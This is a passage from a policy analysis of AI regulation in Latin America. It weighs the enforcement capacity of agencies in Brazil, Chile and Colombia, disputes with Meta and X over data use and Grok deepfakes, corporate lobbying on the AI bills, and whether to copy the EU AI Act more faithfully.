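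European governments have not always chosen independent authorities either. Saverino and colleagues note that all but one of the members of the governing council of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, have links to a ministry. Italy chose two government agencies over its data protection authority, which had campaigned for the job. But it made one agency mainly responsible for promoting AI and gave inspections and sanctions to the other. Colombia's forum proposed a similar division, in which a superintendency would punish breaches and a specialist body would do the technical monitoring.

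### The planned authorities in Brazil and Chile

Brazil can build on an established authority, the ANPD, but its planned system is complicated. The ANPD would coordinate sector regulators, the competition authority, self-regulatory bodies and certification bodies. Earlier plans allowed for a separate AI regulator. The ANPD objected that the two agencies' powers would overlap, and legislators then gave it the leading role. Saverino and colleagues see this as a practical use of existing expertise, but warn that so many bodies could produce conflicting decisions, heavy bureaucracy and unclear responsibility. They point to similar difficulties in enforcing the EU's data protection law.

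Saverino and colleagues also think that AI supervision in Brazil may need a constitutional amendment. Brazil amended its constitution in 2022 to give the federal government explicit powers over data protection, four years after passing its data protection law. The risk that AI will need another amendment is hard to judge because, by their account, the dispute over data protection took place mainly in opinion pieces and produced little scholarship.

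In September 2025 the government turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts by provisional measure, partly so that it could enforce a new law protecting children online. This is a substantial increase, but the posts are not reserved for AI. The same staff must also enforce data protection and the children's law, so it is unclear how many of them could examine a system like SINE.

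Chile has further to go because its bill gives enforcement to a data protection agency that was not yet operating when Saverino and colleagues wrote. A law of December 2024 created the agency and scheduled it to start work in October 2026, with full implementation in December. If it opened on schedule, it is only weeks old. The drafters chose it because AI systems depend on data. Saverino and colleagues object that its mandate centres on privacy and that it does not specialise in product safety or the assessment of AI systems, although the bill's high-risk category also covers harm to health and the environment.

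A separate advisory council, with members from government, business and universities, would help identify high-risk and limited-risk systems. It could provide some of the missing knowledge, but it would not provide the agency with inspectors. The two bodies would also need a way to settle disagreements about a system's tier.

Saverino and colleagues do not compare staff numbers or budgets, so their study is better evidence that institutions' mandates fit their tasks poorly than that the institutions are short of staff. Brookings cites an International Monetary Fund index in which Latin America trails developed countries and China in preparedness for AI. However, the index covers whole economies, so a country with a low score may still have a competent regulator.

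### Lessons from existing transparency rules

Mantilla and Camacho, writing for Derechos Digitales, describe the standards that Chile and Colombia have adopted for the algorithms public bodies use. These standards ought to be simpler to enforce than a full system of risk tiers.

In August 2024, Chile's transparency council, which oversees access to public information, recommended that public bodies publish details of their automated decision systems, including the supplier, the type of data, any impact assessments and a channel for complaints. It also recommended that they not use a system's complexity as an excuse to refuse information. But the council has not monitored whether public bodies follow the recommendations, and Mantilla and Camacho conclude that their effect is uncertain. The lack of monitoring supports the capacity argument, though it does not show that public bodies are failing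 to comply.

Colombia's standards are stricter. In September 2025, after a Constitutional Court ruling, the inspector general's office and the ombudsman issued a joint directive that is binding within the public administration. It requires public bodies to analyse an algorithm's likely impact before they use it, publish information about it and update that information every year, and write transparency duties into contracts with suppliers. It also sets up a monitoring group that includes civil society and must meet at least twice a year. Mantilla and Camacho wrote five months after the directive was issued, too soon to judge compliance. The group's first reviews should help show whether Colombia can supervise even its own algorithms.

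The argument that the institutions to run the tiers are missing comes mainly from Arias Rivera and, in a milder form, from Saverino and colleagues. Derechos Digitales supplies evidence for it but does not use that evidence to object to risk tiers. When Mantilla and Camacho discuss why AI laws may be hard to enforce, they focus on large foreign platforms that resist local authorities, as in Meta's dispute with the ANPD.

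Mantilla and Camacho also give examples of existing institutions doing useful checks. Chile's comptroller general found weaknesses in data storage and security in a police system that predicts where crimes will occur. Buenos Aires's data protection authority audited the city government's chatbot, Boti, and found that nobody was responsible for some of the information systems. It also found no evidence of procedures for recovering data after a failure. Both checks dealt with data management, not whether an algorithm was fair. But they cover part of what a high-risk system needs, and governments could build on them.

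### Building the capacity after the law

Defenders of the bills can reply that a law often creates the institution that enforces it. Brazil passed its data protection law in 2018, and the ANPD's first directors took office only in late 2020. Spain provided for its AI agency in a budget law of December 2021, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Governments rarely hire inspectors for duties that do not yet exist, so if legislators always waited for a competent authority, few new fields would get a regulator.

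This reply works only if the new duties come with funding and staff positions. One participant in the Colombian forum estimated that a new AI agency would cost 14 billion pesos a year, roughly 4.6 million US dollars. The plan gives this as 0.0003 percent of the national budget, but with a budget of more than 500 trillion pesos, the share is closer to 0.003 percent. Either share is small enough that cost alone is a weak reason not to create an agency. But this is one person's estimate, and the agency would still have to compete with private companies for specialists.

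Colombia also has risk-based rules against money laundering, which require banks and many other companies to run systems to manage that risk. The forum's working group on risk concluded that such systems can be effective, but that excessive complexity makes the burden disproportionate. This experience weakens the claim that Latin American states cannot run risk-based rules at all, but it supports Arias Rivera's demand for simpler ones.

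Another reply to the capacity argument is that European authorities may lack capacity too. EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and many missed the date. The Commission gave such delays as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. A missed deadline does not prove that an authority is short of staff, and the authorities' capacity will not be properly tested until those duties apply. But several of the EU's data protection authorities have complained for years that they have too few people. Saverino and colleagues also cite research that found gaps in expertise, resources and leadership at United States federal agencies.

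Weak capacity is therefore not unique to Latin America. But if wealthy European states with shared institutions struggle to set up the system, a country with fewer specialists has more reason to simplify it rather than copy it.

### Starting small and sharing expertise

Phasing in the duties is the most direct way to simplify. Arias Rivera would begin with the strongest safeguards in areas where AI can do particularly serious harm: health, justice, security, surveillance and public services. An organisation's duties would depend on the level of risk and on how much control it has over the technology. He also calls for officials who understand AI, effective inspections and sanctions, and cooperation with foreign regulators. His list of priorities is still long. Security and surveillance alone would keep a new authority busy, and it would have to deal with powerful ministries in those areas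 from the start.

The costed Colombian plan allows 12 months to set up the agency and a second year to expand it, with full capacity from the third. A public register would be compulsory for high-risk and medium-risk systems and voluntary for the rest. Some members of the forum's risk group preferred not to make risk management compulsory for now. That would spare young companies some expense, but without fixed dates a gradual approach can become a permanent delay. The EU's postponement shows that even dates set in law can easily be changed.

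Sector regulators could take on some of the work. Viloria Núñez (2026), in *Regulación inteligente*, a column in a Colombian newspaper, calls for coordination and technical leadership while sector authorities keep their powers. A financial regulator already understands credit decisions, and a health regulator medical devices. But dividing the work among regulators would create the coordination problem that Saverino and colleagues expect in Brazil.

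Levy Yeyati puts more emphasis on new institutions. In the Brookings commentary, which draws on a study with Ángeles Cortesi, he proposes national AI safety units to oversee high-risk systems and training for regulators in auditing and risk modelling. Government and business would jointly run test environments where regulators could observe new applications in realistic conditions. Small and medium-sized firms would have lighter duties and receive technical help. This would answer the worry that a copied law mainly burdens those least able to comply, provided the lighter duties did not extend to small firms selling dangerous systems.

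He also proposes a Latin American AI governance network modeled on the Pan American Health Organization, the regional public health agency. The network's members would share technical capacity, align their rules and run joint pilot projects. Small countries could benefit greatly. Governments often face similar products, so one shared team could examine a product's technical documentation for all of them, while each country studies how its own authorities use it.

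The region already has a smaller example, the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which dates from 2003. It issued recommendations on AI in 2019, and in 2023 its authorities began a coordinated action on ChatGPT's use of personal data. Saverino and colleagues found no other official initiative that would show whether the recommendations had any effect.

Levy Daniel (2023), in *AI Regulation in Latin America Requires a Thoughtful Process*, doubts that governments would sustain a regional alliance. New administrations in the region commonly drop their predecessors' commitments. In Argentina, one government published an AI strategy at the end of its term and the next ignored it. She also argues that cooperation can spread bad laws, citing authoritarian governments that copied problematic parts of Germany's law on online content. She would consider having the region's researchers and other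 experts advise governments instead. Her objection is strongest against a shared political agenda. Governments would have less to disagree about in a network limited to audits and training, but it would still need funding that continues when governments change.

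## The argument that copied rules will not bind foreign technology companies

Much of the AI that Latin Americans use comes from a few large foreign firms, and some critics doubt that rules copied from Europe will bind those firms as they do in the EU. Even a well-staffed authority needs leverage over the companies it regulates. Derechos Digitales points to how Meta and X have treated authorities in the region. Arias Rivera is more concerned with who controls the technology.

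### Why foreign companies obey the EU

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU. Non-EU providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU so that the authorities have someone to deal with.

A Latin American legislature could copy these provisions word for word, but companies have other reasons to obey the EU. Bradford's first condition for the Brussels effect is a large market of wealthy consumers. A company complies when leaving the market would cost it more than following the rules. The EU has about 450 million people. Brazil has fewer than half as many, and its economy is about a ninth the size of the EU's. Colombia's economy is less than a fortieth the size.

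The EU itself struggles to enforce its rules against companies that do not need its market. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a facial-recognition database from photographs it collected online. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it at least €20 million. Clearview denies that EU law applies to it, and France added a penalty for not complying.

The de facto Brussels effect can also bring some European rules to Latin America without any local law. A social network can cheaply offer a form for refusing the use of personal data in one country but not in another, whereas training a separate model for each country would be very expensive. Latin Americans are therefore more likely to benefit automatically from European requirements on how a model is built than from European rights to object or complain.

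### Meta in Brazil and Colombia

Mantilla and Camacho compare how Meta treated Brazil and Colombia, which both have data protection laws modelled on Europe's. In June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that let it use personal data from Facebook and Instagram for its AI. It allowed Europeans to refuse, but not Latin Americans. In early July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the policy there, citing users' consent and the protection of minors. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, with restrictions, after Meta promised Brazilians a way to refuse, which it did not offer Colombians.

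Mantilla and Camacho conclude that the size of a country's user market affects how large technology companies respond to its law. Meta's conduct during the dispute fits this conclusion. It withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil in July but launched its AI assistant there in October, so it evidently chose to accept the ANPD's conditions rather than stay away.

However, the two laws also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of market size. Colombia's law dates from 2012, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR, and follows an older European model. Brazil's law expressly covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Brazil, but Colombia's is much less clear about companies based abroad. In 2024, the maximum fine was about US$650,000 in Colombia and R$50 million (roughly US$9 million) per violation in Brazil.

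The ANPD had also issued an order, and Mantilla and Camacho mention no such order from Colombia's regulator. Meta may have responded more to the order than to the number of users. Even in Europe, Meta paused its plans in June 2024 only after the Irish data protection authority asked it to.

### X's answer over Grok

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into X, began in the last days of 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show minors. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) describes how the company responded.

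On 20 January 2026 the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X prevent such images and remove existing ones. They also wanted an effective complaints channel, according to Agência Brasil (2026). They addressed the recommendation to the Brazilian subsidiary, X Brasil, according to CADE Project's *Brazilian authorities issue joint recommendation to X over Grok AI*. X Brasil replied a week later that it had no technical or legal means to intervene, because X Corp. ran the platform and another company, xAI, ran Grok. It had already argued that Grok's account was like any other user's. Experts told Dias that this was an attempt to pass off the images as user content and so escape liability.

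Brazilian courts had rejected the separate-companies argument before. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended X nationwide after the company defied court orders, and collected X's fines from the bank accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X returned that October after paying the fines, blocking the user accounts at issue and naming a legal representative in Brazil.

X reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts over Grok, and said that on 20 January it had stopped all users worldwide from generating non-consensual images of real people. But the authorities ran their own tests and found that the failures persisted. Reuters reporters who submitted photographs of themselves in January got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. On 11 February the authorities called X's measures insufficient and ordered it to prove within five days that it had put safeguards in place.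 Prosecutors also demanded monthly reports with figures on removals and suspensions, according to Digital Policy Alert.

In *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*, MLex expected a first ruling in the Grok investigation by the end of June, but none appears to have become public. Salvatico (2026) reported in mid-June, in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, that people were still using Grok to create and host pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and politicians. In late November the authorities were still checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

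In a compliance plan for Brazil's 2026 elections, X (2026) repeats that its subsidiary, X Brasil, cannot intervene in the platform or in Grok. But X accepts in a footnote that the companies operating the platform are subject to Brazil's internet law. The remaining dispute is therefore largely about which company is responsible for Grok.

Smaller markets have sometimes had quicker results. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok entirely, according to Firstpost, and TRT World reports that Malaysia restored access after safeguards were added. Malaysia has fewer people than Colombia, so a government's willingness to block a service may matter as much as the size of its market. But Malaysia might have achieved less alone, because regulators in several larger countries were also putting pressure on X at the time.

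### From data protection to AI laws

Mantilla and Camacho expect, by analogy with these experiences, that future AI laws will lead to disputes over how to serve legal documents on a company with no local address and over whether a local subsidiary belongs to the same group. They think companies in these disputes are ultimately challenging the authority of Latin American states to give them orders at all.

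The analogy is reasonable for such procedural disputes because they depend little on what the law regulates. The companies would often be the same, and in Brazil so would the main authority. The Grok case is directly relevant because it already concerns an AI system. Brazil's bill might have helped in that case. Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Dias that the bill would require companies to assess and test systems before release, which Brazilian law does not now explicitly require.

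The argument is weaker for most high-risk systems. Meta and X deal directly with millions of users, whereas software that ranks job applicants or assesses patients usually reaches people through a local employer or hospital. A regulator can inspect and fine that employer or hospital even if the foreign provider ignores its letters. Governments also buy many of these systems and can refuse to sign a contract without the documentation they need.

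The cases also predate some of Brazil's more successful enforcement. The law protecting children online took effect in March 2026, and an ANPD planning note refers to further inspection and sanctioning powers under two decrees issued in May. In August the ANPD ordered the American platform Discord to suspend live streams in Brazil three working days after opening an inspection, according to O Popular. It did so before Discord's deadline to reply. Panho (2026) reported in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* that the agency would check AI tools next.

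Later that month the ANPD fined TikTok R$153.7 million (about US$30 million) over its handling of children's data. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to a plan to correct the violations (ANPD, 2026), though the company could still appeal (O Dia, *Agência multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 milhões por falha na proteção*, 2026).

The ANPD's powers grew between the Grok recommendation in January and the Discord order in August, while Brazil's market did not grow noticeably. The comparison is rough, since the companies and services differ, but it suggests that a Latin American state can improve its position by changing its law. The sums remain modest. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok more than ten times as much, €345 million, over children's data in 2023. The ANPD also has trouble enforcing simpler duties. In June it was considering proceedings against 21 public bodies and companies that had not answered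 orders to name a data protection officer and open a channel for the public, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026).

### Duties without control

A local deployer is easier to regulate than a foreign provider, but it may be unable to comply. Arias Rivera gives the example of a small Colombian company that uses a foreign model but cannot see its training data, architecture, evaluation procedures or internal safeguards. If the law required the company to explain the model's results, only the foreign developer could provide the explanation.

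Public bodies have the same difficulty. Colombia's prosecution service uses IBM software, known as Fiscal Watson, to find similar criminal complaints. Mantilla and Camacho report that its inner workings are unknown, mainly because IBM's intellectual property rights protect them, and that no outsider knows exactly which data sources it indexes. A suspect who wanted to know why the software had linked two complaints would need information from IBM, even if the prosecutors were willing to help.

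Arias Rivera argues that Bill 025 would add to the problem because it does not apply to foreign providers as clearly as the AI Act does. The bill covers developers, providers and deployers, but local deployers could have duties over technology they do not control.

This fault is a departure from the EU text. The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its technical documentation and requires it to give deployers enough information to interpret the output. A deployer asked to explain a decision has to describe the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but not how the model works internally. A closer copy would therefore protect Arias Rivera's small company better, at least on paper.

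He proposes scaling duties to each party's control over the system as well as to risk. An employer that uses a foreign model to rank applicants decides whether to use it, what data to enter and whether a person checks the ranking. It could reasonably be required to notify applicants, provide human review and give them a way to complain. The developer would have to document the training data and test the model for discrimination.

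X Brasil's defence that it does not control Grok shows how companies could exploit such a rule. Legislators would need to hold companies in the same group jointly responsible, as the Supreme Court did in 2024. They would also have to decide what happens when a foreign provider ignores its duties. If the deployer could keep using the model, nobody would be responsible for it. If the deployer had to stop, small companies might lose useful tools, but providers would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

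### Who shapes the bills

Foreign companies can also influence the rules before they become law. Brazil's main AI bill grew out of the work of a commission of jurists, which the Senate set up in 2022 to merge earlier proposals. In a 2024 article in the journal *Internet & Sociedade*, García and Venturini analysed which sectors took part in the commission's public hearings. According to Mantilla and Camacho's summary, they found that the process was unequal and that the private sector, especially large technology companies, overshadowed other groups. Mantilla and Camacho give no percentages, so the size of the imbalance is hard to judge. García and Venturini also found that the fast pace and short deadlines could shut out groups without experience of such processes.

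The pattern appeared earlier in consultations on AI strategies, a softer form of policy. Derechos Digitales studied these consultations in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, and found that businesses participated more than universities and civil society combined.

Lobbying continued after the Senate passed the bill. The Brazilian fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos reported in January 2026 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made at least 83 visits to members of the congressional committee on the bill. According to Mantilla and Camacho, several members then took more flexible positions, for instance on AI for surveillance and public security. The timing suggests that the visits influenced them, but lobbyists often visit politicians who already agree with them. A count of visits by civil-society groups would help put the figure in context. Mantilla and Camacho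 add that Brazil has no clear rules on corporate lobbying, which makes influence harder to trace.

In December 2024, Derechos Digitales attributed the weakening of Brazil's mandatory rights assessments to company pressure. The Senate's text still provides for an algorithmic impact assessment of high-risk systems, so the assessment that became optional is probably the preliminary one that determines a system's tier. That would still be a serious loss, because a company that skips the preliminary assessment may never classify its system as high-risk, and may then ignore the stricter duties.

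*Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social* (Mendes, 2024) summarises the discussions at an August 2024 workshop in Rio de Janeiro, organised by Derechos Digitales and several academic and activist networks. Participants blamed the speed of the technology and lobbying by large companies for rushed debates that left out universities, unions, civil society and marginalised groups. The complaint about haste fits Brazil less well now, after a further 12 hearings and repeated delays in the Chamber of Deputies, although long debates can also favour companies that can afford to attend them all.

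Mendes reports that participants thought rules based on levels of risk and on precaution would be more suitable than the current commercially driven approach, especially for predictive systems with serious consequences for people. They objected to who decides what counts as dangerous, and they wanted risk models developed in Latin America.

### Lighter rules, or a more faithful copy

The companies' main argument for lighter rules is that strict ones discourage investment and innovation. In a smaller market, this is partly the Brussels effect in reverse, because if compliance costs much the same everywhere, a company has more reason to withhold a product from Colombia than from the EU. Meta made this threat credible when it withdrew its AI tools from Brazil, although only for a few months. Some participants at the Rio workshop also feared that over-regulation could harm innovation.

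The cost of compliance is a poor reason to drop duties that companies will have to meet in Europe anyway. A provider that has already tested and documented a system for the EU could reuse much of the same documentation in Brazil or Chile. The extra cost would come mainly from translation, local testing and rules that differ from the European ones. This favours staying close to the EU text, and so counts against both companies that want weaker rules and critics who want original ones.

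Several of the weaknesses in the bills come from diluting the EU model. Bill 025's reach over foreign providers is less certain. Brazil's bill calculates fines on turnover in Brazil alone, and its tier assessment has probably become optional. Copying the AI Act more faithfully would fix these faults, but legislators who tried would face the same lobbyists and might fail to pass anything. In 2023 a scheduled vote on a different Brazilian bill, on online platforms, did not take place. Google had campaigned against that bill and put a warning about it on its homepage the day before the vote was due, according to *Brazil*, an account by the Dutch research organisation SOMO.

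Even an exact copy of the AI Act would not give Colombia the EU's bargaining power. Latin American countries might gain some of that power by acting together, since a company that can ignore an order from Colombia would find it harder to ignore the same order from Brazil, Mexico and Chile as well. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 660 million people, more than the EU, though the region is poorer on average and has no common regulator. The Rio participants wanted common regional human rights standards and pressure on the technology industry to respect them.
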